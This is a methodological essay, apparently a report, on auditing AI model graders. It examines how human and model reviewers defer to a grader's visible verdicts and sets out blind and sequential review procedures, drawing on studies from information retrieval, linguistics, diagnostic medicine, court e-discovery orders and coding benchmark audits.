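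People and models may also be misled by the same features of an answer. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a reviewer checking a label that ranks the longer of two answers higher. If successive reviewers all favour length, each will approve the label. A method that treats their approvals as independent will become more confident with each one, and Yang and colleagues prove that it can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. In the equation example, a second auditor would add little information if she too checked only the algebra.

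The analyst also needs to know a, the auditor's accuracy. In the example, she would estimate an error rate of 17.1% if she assumed the auditor was right 95% of the time, but 7.7% if she assumed 85%. One way to measure a is to give the auditor items whose right answers are already settled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly tested how well GPT-5.4 could judge whether two items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The main analysis then relied on these rates holding across all 65,704 of its pairs. An audit likewise relies on its auditors being as accurate on the audited items as they were on the settled ones.

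A less accurate auditor also makes the estimate noisier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result by Lang and Reiczigel that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², where J is q₀ + q₁ − 1. For the auditor in the example, J is 0.8. If she were right only 70% of the time, J would be 0.4, and the margin of error would grow from about 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. At 50% she would be guessing, and her labels would provide no information about the grader, however many she produced. The same paper warns against using one set of accuracy figures to compare two models if the judge is not equally accurate on both. For example, an auditor may check one system's short answers more accurately than another's long ones.

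### The effect on prediction-powered inference

Many organisations want to know how often the system under evaluation is right, and care about the grader's error rate only because it affects that figure. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines model predictions for a large set with trusted labels for a small one. To estimate an average, it uses:

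estimate = (average of f over all items) − (average of f − Y over the labelled items)

Here f is the grader's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Y is the human label. The second average, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates how far the grader's verdicts overstate or understate the system's success. The method needs no assumptions about the grader's accuracy, but it treats Y as the truth. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes human labels as the anchor that makes this and related methods reliable.

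When an auditor defers, Y becomes equal to f, so the difference for that item becomes zero. Differences that were already zero don't change. On average, the correction is therefore multiplied by 1 − d, and the estimate moves towards the grader's own average.

This effect is hard to see in the worked example because the grader's errors nearly cancel. It passes 69% of the items, and 70% are correct. Suppose instead that the grader scores a weaker system that is right only 30% of the time. If it still accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, it passes 41% of that system's answers. To isolate the effect of deference, suppose also that the auditor would make no mistakes when the grader's verdict is hidden.

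On a random sample, her blind labels give an average correction of 11 percentage points, so the estimate is 41% − 11% = 30%, which is correct. If she sees the verdicts and defers half the time, the correction is 5.5 points and the estimate is 35.5%. If she always deferred (d = 100%), her labels would not change the grader's 41% estimate.

Deference also makes the wrong estimate look more precise. The width of the confidence interval depends mainly on how much f − Y varies from item to item, and deference reduces that variation. With 1,000 audited items and a very large number of unaudited ones, the 95% interval from blind labels runs from about 27.5% to 32.5%. The interval from verdict-first labels is narrower, from about 33.7% to 37.3%, and excludes the correct value.

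*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a version in which the analyst multiplies the correction by a number λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, only the model's predictions remain. A deferring auditor has the same effect as setting λ to 1 − d, except that nobody chose or knows the value.

### The TREC 2024 support study

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations of search systems, provides data from a real language-model judge. In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), systems answered questions and cited passages for each sentence. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and human judges whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all.

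The study covered 45 submissions and 36 topics. On 22 topics, the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's label and produced 6,742 labels. On the other 14, they saw its label and produced 4,165. The judges' labels exactly matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when its label was hidden and 72% of the time when it was visible.

The two sets of topics were different, so the 16-point gap might partly reflect easier material in the second. GPT-4o labelled both sets on its own, which allows a partial check. It chose "partial support", the label people accepted least often, for 36% of the first set and 32% of the second, a difference too small to explain much of the gap. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), the shorter conference version, includes the complete cross-tables. If GPT-4o's labels had occurred in the second set's proportions, and the from-scratch judges had agreed with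 each label at their usual rate, agreement would have been about 57%. The second set's passages could still have been easier in ways that GPT-4o's labels don't reveal.

Most of the extra agreement came on borderline items. When GPT-4o chose "partial support", people agreed 33% of the time when working from scratch and 59% of the time when they saw the label. People chose "no support" where GPT-4o chose "full support" about as often either way, on 5.9% of items from scratch and 6.3% with the label visible. Thakur and colleagues take this to mean that people tended to go along with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake.

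### Better labels or borrowed labels

Visible labels could have raised agreement by helping the human judges notice things they had missed, or by pulling them towards GPT-4o whether it was right or not. The agreement rate cannot distinguish between these two effects.

In the worked example, seeing the verdict raises the auditor's agreement with the grader from 79.6% to 89.8% but lowers her accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. If her accuracy without the verdict were only 80%, seeing it would raise her agreement from 72.2% to 86.1% and her accuracy to 83.5%. In both cases she defers at the same rate, regardless of whether the grader is right. Under the example's assumptions, deference changes her accuracy by d(1 − a − e), where d is the rate at which she defers, a is her accuracy without the verdict, and e is the grader's error rate. Deference therefore helps when she would make more mistakes than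 the grader on her own, and hurts when she would make fewer.

Someone therefore has to judge the items again. Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements between the human judges and GPT-4o from each topic, 537 in total, and an independent judge assessed them from scratch. In the from-scratch condition, the independent judge agreed with the original human judge 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. In the other condition, the figures were 37% and 52%. The original judges had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic.

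If the independent person was usually right, GPT-4o judged the disputed items better than the humans did, and seeing its labels may well have made the human labels more accurate. But this was one person's opinion, and re-judging only the disagreements leaves out every item on which the human and GPT-4o made the same mistake.

The figures also give a rough idea of how selectively the judges deferred to GPT-4o's label. If those who saw it had deferred only when it was right, the remaining disagreements would have favoured the human about 49% of the time, assuming the topics were otherwise comparable. If they had deferred equally often whether it was right or wrong, the share would have stayed at 31%. The actual share was 37%, which is closer to the second figure. This is only suggestive, because the two conditions had roughly 330 and 210 pairs and covered different topics, but it gives some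 reason to doubt that the judges used GPT-4o's labels mainly to find their own mistakes.

Agreement between annotators is even less informative, because it can change little even when they often defer to the model. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, compared the same annotators with a model's hints and, on 500 fresh samples, without them. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, and the study concludes that the hints had a negligible influence. But it did not report how often the annotators agreed with the model. In the worked example, two auditors who err and defer independently of each other would have a kappa of 0.60 when blind and only 0.66 when both see the verdicts, even though each drops half of her disagreements with the grader.

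### Labelling the same items both ways

A cleaner comparison uses the same items in both conditions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote without help, and five others labelled it with a model's suggestions. A theme counted as correct if at least three of the five chose it.

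The researchers then scored the models against each set of labels using F1, which penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44 and 0.79. The models' answers were identical in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from differences in the human labels.

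The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Unaided crowdworkers found four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Some of the extra labels might be good ones that the unaided group missed, since the themes are open to interpretation and no expert settled the answers. Schroeder and colleagues also note that specialists might be less easily influenced than crowdworkers.

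An older experiment on grammar does include a quality check. A parser is a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others, and researchers often build the answer key for testing parsers by having people correct a parser's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this practice on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one person wrote an analysis from scratch and a second person corrected it. A third person corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another called RBG. The result was three answer keys for the same sentences.

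| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a human draft | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's draft | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's draft | 84.4 | 87.9 |

Each score is the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right governing word and the right grammatical relation. The parsers were nearly tied on the human-based key, but each scored clearly higher than the other on the key that came from its own draft. Turbo's apparent error was 39% lower on its own key than on the human-based key, and RBG's was 32% lower. If the human-based key stands for blind judgment, these percentages are the deference rates. They are only approximate, because the people who corrected the human drafts could also have deferred to what they saw.

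Each parser also scored higher against the other parser's key than against the human-based one, probably because the two parsers shared some tendencies that the correctors accepted. Showing auditors one grader's verdicts could similarly inflate the measured accuracy of a second grader built on a related model.

These correctors were careful and experienced. They were linguistics and engineering students who had trained for two months and then annotated sentences for five more. They did not know where the drafts came from. To discourage passive approval, the form included a mark that they had to delete before approving a word's analysis.

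For each sentence, a fifth student who had not worked on it ranked the competing analyses without knowing their origin. Where the keys differed, these judges preferred the human-based version 57% to 64% of the time, depending on the parser and the type of label. They preferred it 74% to 85% of the time when a corrector had approved something that only one parser had proposed, but were much closer to evenly split when both parsers had proposed it. In this experiment, at least, the higher scores came with worse labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar comparison between fully manual and human-verified labels for language-model judges.

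### The rule in diagnostic medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test. They compare its results with a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the disease. If a doctor already knows the new test's result when she interprets the reference standard, that knowledge may bias her towards the same result and make the test look more accurate. In a grader audit, the grader corresponds to the new test and the auditor's label to the reference standard.

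*QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) made this concern a standard part of reviewing diagnostic studies. It requires reviewers to ask whether the people interpreting the reference standard knew the result of the test under study. NICE, the British health-guidance body, includes the checklist in its *Tools and resources* for assessing such studies. Failing to report blinding also counts against a study. *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance of the Sapporo criteria*, which reviewed criteria for diagnosing an autoimmune clotting disorder, rated one study "high risk" because the test had informed the reference standard, and four "unclear" because they did not report whether it had.

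*Less is more*, a review of tests for leaks after rectal cancer surgery, makes a reasonable exception by also accepting a clinical outcome as the reference standard, whether or not anyone was blind. The equivalent in a grader audit would be an answer that a program can check, for example by substituting x = 1 into the equation. Someone would still have to run the program on both the items the grader passed and those it failed.

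Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the size of the bias from 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in people with the disease by the odds in people without it. They found that this ratio was 1.3 times as high when the people interpreting the reference standard knew the test result (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9).

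That factor of 1.3 is much smaller than the worked example would predict. In the example, the grader's odds ratio computed from the auditor's labels is 12.6 under blind review and about 66 under verdict-first review, more than five times as high. A factor of 1.3 would correspond to a deference rate of about 10%, and the upper end of the interval to about 23%. Many reference standards may leave less room for interpretation than a judgment of whether an essay or a proof is good, which would make doctors harder to sway. The comparison was also between different studies, not two readings of the same cases, so other differences in study design could have hidden or exaggerated the effect. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Rutjes, 2004), a later systematic review, found the evidence on this kind of bias to be limited.

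## Running a blind review

Even if the form omits the verdict, the auditor may work out what the grader decided from how the items were selected, named or sorted. The review is then not blind, and her labels have the same weakness as labels from a verdict-first review.

### From the sample to the comparison

American courts have issued unusually precise instructions for a similar check. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side requests, and software often selects which documents lawyers read. The 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois) prescribes how a party must check that it has not missed too many of the requested documents.

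The party divides its documents into those reviewers marked relevant, those reviewers marked irrelevant, and those the software excluded without anyone reading them. It draws 500 at random from each of the first two groups and 2,000 from the third, and merges them into one set with no sign of where a document came from or how anyone had coded it. A lawyer who knows the case codes all 3,000. The party makes a table comparing the lawyer's decisions with the documents' original groups only after the lawyer has finished.

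An audit of a model grader can follow the same order:

1. Draw the sample at random from the grader's stored verdicts, and record each item's chance of selection.
2. Copy the problem, the output and the marking instructions into a new file under new, random item numbers. Someone who is not auditing keeps the key that links these numbers to the grader's records.
3. Shuffle the items and assign them to auditors at random.
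4. Collect the labels, let auditors correct their own until the batch is complete, and then lock the file.
5. Use the key to join the labels to the verdicts, and calculate the error rate.

In the first step, sending people only the items on which the grader reported low confidence leaves its confident mistakes unchecked, which Dietz warns is a problem if the grader's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the second step, copying only the necessary fields is safer than deleting the forbidden ones, because a deletion can miss a field that nobody thought about.

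The lock is needed because people are tempted to recheck the disagreements once they can see them. In the worked example, the blind auditor disagrees with 204 of 1,000 verdicts, 87 of them because of her own mistakes. If she rechecked only those 204 and corrected all 87, her labels would improve and 117 disagreements would remain. But the usual formula would still subtract 10% for her mistakes, so it would put the grader's error rate at 2.1% instead of 13%. An organisation that wants the corrected labels can store them in a separate column.

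### What gives the verdict away

Several things that an annotation tool may display by default disclose the verdict or a good part of it.

| What the auditor can see | How it discloses the verdict |
|---|---|
| Score | A score of 3 out of 10 is a fail to anyone who knows the pass mark. |
| Written rationale | "Each line follows from the one before" accompanies a pass. If the grader comments only on fails, an empty comment box also means a pass. |
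| Confidence | "98% likely to be correct" is a pass. A figure for the grader's certainty hides the direction but suggests which items need little effort. |
| Highlighted passages | A mark on "x = 1" tells the auditor that the grader found a fault there. |
| Queue or file name | A folder called "accepted, batch 3" names the verdict. |
| Sort order | In a list sorted by score, the auditor notices the quality falling and can guess where the passes end. |
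| Reason for selection | "Possible wrong accept" implies a pass. "Grader disagrees with reference answer" gives the verdict to anyone who compares the output with the reference. |
| Colleagues' labels | A colleague may have seen the verdict and followed it. Even a blind colleague's label can act as an anchor. |
| Attempt number | A second attempt suggests that the grader failed the first. |

The output itself can contain clues, particularly about which system wrote it. An auditor who knows that one system usually scores well can guess the grader's verdicts on its outputs, so Dietz recommends hiding system names and showing outputs in random order.

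Reviewers may also remember information from earlier work. The Northern District of Illinois allows lawyers who took part in the original review to code the validation sample, even though they may recall some of the documents. For a grader audit, it is safer to exclude anyone who has been reading the grader's logs.

Once the labels are locked, the organiser can test the blinding by asking auditors to guess the grader's verdict on each item. They will often be right even without a leak, since they were judging the same thing. In the worked example, an auditor with no other clue does best by guessing that the grader agreed with her, and she is right 79.6% of the time. A clearly higher figure would suggest that the verdicts had leaked.

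### Why a queue of passes is not blind

An organisation that worries mainly about wrong accepts may send its auditors only items that the grader accepted. Auditors who know this know every verdict, and those who aren't told may infer it from how few items they fail. In the example, 91% of accepted items are correct, compared with 70% of all items, so a blind auditor would fail 17% of the accepted items but 34% of a random sample.

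Including rejected items fixes this. A simple random sample contains both kinds, about 69% passes and 31% fails in the example. If the organiser wants a different mix, the analyst has to correct for that with weights. Suppose the sample has 200 of the 690 accepted items and 200 of the 310 rejected ones. Each accepted item in the sample then gets a weight of 690/200 = 3.45, and each rejected one gets a weight of 310/200 = 1.55.

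On average, the blind auditor disagrees with the grader on 33.9 of the accepted items and 56.1 of the rejected ones. The weighted total is 33.9 × 3.45 + 56.1 × 1.55, or about 204 disagreements per 1,000 items. From this total, the formula recovers the true error rate of 13%. Without the weights, 90 disagreements in 400 items would give an estimate of 15.6%. The Illinois order also weights its samples, multiplying the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of the group it came from.

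The organiser can tell auditors that the set contains both passes and fails without saying how many of each. Including only a few fails won't help much, though, because if 90% of the set are passes, an auditor who assumes every item is a pass will be right 90% of the time.

Reviewing one group first can also undo the mixing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), adopted nearly the same protocol but tried to save labour. The party reviews 300 documents from the relevant group, then chooses the size of the sample from the irrelevant group so that the margin of error is at most 3 percentage points, with a limit of 2,500 documents. The order also requires the party to merge the two samples and hide their origin. These steps seem hard to reconcile, because a reviewer who codes the first 300 documents separately could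 easily guess which group they came from. A pilot batch with documents from both groups would allow the same saving without this problem.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems in which a system writes a patch (a change to the code) and automated tests decide whether it works. Four people who maintain the software projects involved reviewed 296 AI-written patches that had passed the tests and said whether they would accept each one.

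The maintainers could not run their usual tests on the old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It kept the review blind to authorship by not saying whether a person or an AI had written each patch and by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. METR used these human patches to measure noise in the maintainers' decisions, but including them did not hide the grader's verdict, because they had all passed the tests too.

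The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. Even after adjustment for this baseline, the automated grader scored the models about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. Knowing that a patch had passed may have made the maintainers more lenient, in which case blind reviewers would have accepted even fewer AI patches. But if they were equally lenient towards the human patches, the adjustment would remove much of this effect. Not every rejection is a grader error, because the maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, which the tests do not measure.

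For its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. It had some evidence for this. Among 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, the tests had rejected valid patches on only one problem. But these patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random draw, so they can't replace a properly mixed sample.

### Help that does not carry the verdict

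A blind auditor can have help, as long as it is the same whether the grader passed or failed the item. The task's specification and a blank rubric meet this condition, but a rubric with the grader's ticks on it does not. For the equation problem, the marking instructions could include substituting every proposed answer into the original equation. An auditor who does this will find that x = 1 fails, and the instruction does not reveal the grader's verdict because it appears on every item.

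A reference answer is also safe in this sense, and it saves a lot of time. But if the grader used the same reference, an error in it would mislead both the auditor and the grader in the same way, and the audit would record agreement.

Auditors can also use tools to make their own checks, such as a calculator, a search engine or a place to run code. When the grader is a set of tests, as on SWE-bench, running those tests reproduces the verdict, so auditors would need to write their own tests. Asking a chatbot whether the solution is correct creates a similar problem, especially if the chatbot and the grader are the same model. The instructions should probably mention this, since an auditor under time pressure might not think of it as looking at the verdict.

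### Unreliable labels and shifting standards

Some evidence backs Dietz's objection that blind review leaves people without support in a demanding task. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted, and the judges in the TREC support study overlooked statements in the middle of a passage. Dietz and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell afterwards why someone chose a label when that single label stands for several criteria.

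People also change their standards as they work, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine people who had built language-model software use EvalGen, a tool that drafts criteria and automatic checks while the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them.

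As the participants marked more outputs, they redefined some criteria and changed which ones they used, and several revised earlier marks. Three found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind. Some criteria, such as whether a text stays under a word limit, are also hard to judge by eye.

Criteria should drift less in an audit, because auditors usually receive a finished set, whereas these participants were inventing theirs. Some drift is still likely, because written instructions rarely cover every case. While marking, one participant discovered rules that the task's prompt did not contain. Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which is reasonable advice for an audit too. Auditors can practise on items outside the sample and settle the rubric before they begin the audit.

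Random order limits the effect of any remaining drift in an auditor's standards. If she grows stricter over the day and sees all the grader's passes in the morning and all its fails in the afternoon, the drift will look like a difference between the two groups. Shuffling the queue spreads the drift across both. The analyst can also check for drift directly. METR's maintainers saw the same problem several times with different patches, so METR tested whether they became harsher or more lenient in later rounds and found no sign of either.

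Dietz proposes a different division of labour, in which people write the criteria and a model checks the outputs against them. An expert reads several outputs and highlights or notes the information that matters. She sorts each piece, called a nugget, into "must have", "should have" or "avoid". The model may tidy the wording but may not suggest nuggets. It then searches every output for every nugget, and a formula turns the matches into a score. For the equation, the expert might list "states that x = 6 is a solution" under "must have" and "presents x = 1 as a solution" under "avoid".

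This approach partly answers the objection. The expert commits to criteria before any model produces a verdict, and each remaining decision is small enough to check. But someone still has to measure how often the model matches wrongly, which requires another blind audit, though of an easier question. Dietz's tool also shows the expert which outputs a nugget would match while she is still choosing its wording. That helps her notice a vague criterion, but it may also lead her towards criteria that are easy for the model to apply. She should not later audit matches she has already seen. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no experiment on whether it produces better labels.

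### Blinding a second model

Some organisations have a second language model review the first one's verdicts. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) say in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that this reviewer needs blinding too. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, they gave the model only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, they also told it that the text was a revision and gave it an attempt number and a "prior score", which they had drawn at random from below 4. In a third, they mentioned the revision but gave no score. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings, and 185,271 of the 192,000 attempted evaluations produced a usable score.

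Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the earlier score and its details. The largest standardised effect (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the typical spread of the scores) was 0.71, for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores changed most in raw points, by 0.71 on the five-point range, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for code review, at 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other tasks.

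The earlier score may not account for all of this effect, because the prompt that included it also contained the attempt number and the note about a revision. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without any of these details, 4.80 with the note about a revision and 4.36 with all of them. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference there, so the model seems to have reacted more to the earlier failure itself than to how low the score was. The experiment didn't include a high earlier score, which would more closely resemble a wrong accept.

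They also tested verdicts given as words, using 441 messages from a compliance system that people had correctly labelled. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it, so including it cut the number of corrections by 48%. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without it, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%) when the prompt included it.

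These figures imply very different deference rates. On the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the old label 34% of the time when the label was hidden and 18% when it was shown, a fall of about 46%. For the labels the researchers had made up, disagreement fell from 89% to 81%, or by about 8%. The classifier's real errors were on messages that GPT-4.1 also found hard, while many of the invented errors were easy to reject. This supports the earlier concern that experiments with invented errors understate deference.

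Telling the model to ignore the earlier information worked in only some cases. With this instruction, the old label no longer reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages. But on a summarisation task, scores dropped about as much with the instruction (0.46 points) as without it (0.43), and asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore regard leaving the information out as the direct safeguard. In practice, this means giving the second model a fresh prompt without the first model's conversation, comments or file names.

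### The reviews behind two benchmark audits

In 2026 OpenAI published two coding benchmark audits that relied on large human reviews. The reviews tested the soundness of the benchmarks' problems and tests rather than the accuracy of a model grader, but OpenAI faced the same choice about what to show reviewers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the reviewed problems had serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

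The report does not describe the materials the engineers saw, so it is unclear whether they included a model's flag or analysis. It is also unclear whether the engineers knew that o3 had struggled with every problem they reviewed, or whether the second team knew that it was receiving only problems someone had already criticised. As described, the second check could remove a mistaken criticism but could not find a fault that the engineers had missed.

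The selection also limits what the audit could find. A test that lets faulty patches through makes a problem look easy, so a search among problems that a model often fails is unlikely to uncover such a test. METR's queue of passes is instead unlikely to reveal tests that reject correct patches. Because of the audit's selection, the 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems it examined, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not examine the other 362.

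The July audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is more informative about the order of review. It covers SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries before making the final judgment, which is close to verdict-first review.

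In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. They formed a judgment from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the model's analysis, and then assigned a label. OpenAI does not say whether they recorded that first judgment. If they did not, nobody can tell how often the analysis changed their minds.

The engineers classed 249 tasks as broken, while the agents and the researcher classed 200. Since the engineers found more faults than the automated review did, they evidently did not just copy it. But the report does not describe mixing in any unflagged tasks or state whether the engineers knew that the filter had flagged every task they received. Someone who expects a fault in each task may look until she finds one, and the engineers classed 87% of the queue as broken. If OpenAI had added a random selection of the 445 unflagged tasks, the engineers'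 labels would have shown how many broken tasks the filter had missed and how often engineers find fault with unflagged tasks.

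## Recording a first judgment before revealing the verdict

In sequential review, the auditor records a blind label before she sees the grader's verdict, then a second label that draws on the grader's work. This takes one more step per item than blind review.

### The procedure

The organiser prepares the sample as for a blind review. Each item then goes through six steps:

1. The auditor marks the output correct or incorrect.
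2. She states her confidence, for example as a percentage chance that the output is correct.
3. The software locks both answers.
4. The software displays the grader's verdict, with its comment if there is one.
5. The auditor keeps or revises her label, restates her confidence and gives a short reason.
6. The software stores both labels, both confidence figures and the reason.

Recording auditors' confidence can reveal influence that doesn't change their labels. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked crowdworkers whether offenders would be rearrested, and collected both a yes-or-no answer and a probability. When participants saw a risk-assessment tool's estimate, they moved their probabilities substantially towards it but rarely changed their yes-or-no answers. An auditor might similarly go from 90% to 60% sure that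 an output is wrong without changing her label. The form still needs to ask for the label separately, because an analyst may not be able to infer it from the probability. Many participants in the study predicted a rearrest while putting its probability well below 50%.

The form should start with no answers filled in. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists rated the likelihood of various findings on X-rays using sliders that started at 0%. About three-quarters of the ratings were 0%, and the researchers could not tell whether a radiologist was certain a finding was absent or had left the slider alone.

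The auditor should give a reason both when she keeps her label and when she revises it, so that agreeing with the grader takes as much work as disagreeing.

### Which label to use

The first label is for estimating the grader's error rate. In the worked example, the auditor's first labels disagree with 204 of the 1,000 verdicts, and the usual formula converts this into the true error rate of 13%. The second label is for decisions about individual items, such as what to put in an answer key.

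Suppose the auditor reconsiders all 204 disagreements after the reveal. She was wrong in 87 and corrects 60 of those labels. She was right in the other 117 but changes 12 of those labels to match the grader's verdict.

| | First labels | Second labels |
|---|---|---|
| Items she labels correctly | 900 | 948 |
| Disagreements with the grader | 204 | 132 |
| Estimated error rate of the grader | 13% | 4% |

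Her second labels are more accurate than her first, but they give a much worse estimate of the grader's error rate. Using her improved accuracy of 94.8% in the formula raises the estimate only to 8.9%. The formula assumes that her errors are independent of the grader's, but she is now wrong on 19% of the items the grader got wrong and on 3% of the rest.

Revising labels can also make them worse. Where the auditor and the grader disagree, her first label is right on 117 items and mistaken on 87, so revising improves her overall accuracy only if she revises mistaken labels at more than about 1.3 times (117/87) the rate at which she revises right ones. In general, this threshold is e·a / ((1 − e)(1 − a)), where e is the grader's error rate and a is the auditor's accuracy on her own. If the grader were wrong on only 1% of items, the threshold would be about 0.09, and even accepting every verdict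 would improve her labels.

On 13 of the 1,000 items, the auditor and the grader make the same mistake, so revealing the grader's verdict gives her no reason to look again. If she reconsiders only the disagreements, her accuracy can't exceed 98.7%, even if she resolves every one correctly.

### First judgments when the advice is wrong

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested how much it helps to make a first judgment before seeing the advice. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish participants each judged three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which contradicted the statements in the third case.

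One group first confirmed or modified the AI's rating and then gave their own rating on a screen that no longer showed the AI's. The other group gave their own rating before they saw the AI's. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first gave the rating that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. Judging first lowered accuracy in the other two cases, where the AI was right. Of those who judged first, 35% got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the AI's ratings.

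In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. The researchers dropped the more ambiguous statements to make the right answer obvious. Participants rated guilt on a scale from 0 to 100, and the table gives the average ratings.

| Statements point to | Judged first, AI later right | Judged first, AI later wrong | Saw AI first, AI right | Saw AI first, AI wrong |
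|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | 18.9 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | 77.8 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 70.8 |

People who judged first gave similar ratings whether the AI was right or wrong, as expected, since they had not yet seen its rating. People who saw a wrong AI rating before judging gave ratings 9 or 10 points closer to it than those who judged first, even though the cases were easy. When the AI was right, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the larger benefit of correct advice in the first experiment may not be reliable.

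### What happens after the reveal

Recording a first judgment did not protect people's second judgment from the AI's errors. In the third case of Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, the group that judged first was 66% accurate before seeing the AI's wrong rating and 43% accurate afterward. The other group, which judged with the AI's rating on the screen, was 34% accurate, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. In the second experiment, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

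Few participants adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 people in the first experiment who judged before seeing the AI's answer, 10 ended with its wrong rating and 32 with the right one, so the other 32 chose "medium". An auditor who grades essays on a scale might compromise in the same way. Counting only exact matches with the grader would then understate its influence on her second score.

The wording of the second step may have contributed to the drop. After giving their own rating, participants had to confirm or modify the AI's, which made the AI's answer the starting point. An audit form should instead show the auditor her own first label and give her the option to change it.

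Another experiment found a similar loss in final answers. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 crowdworkers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given one of three designs intended to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button if they wanted it.

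When the AI was wrong, participants who were shown its suggestion from the start identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the three other designs combined and 49% for people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. People in the answer-first design gave their first answer without the AI, so about half of those answers should have been right. If their final accuracy was close to the combined 27%, many of them must have given up a right answer.

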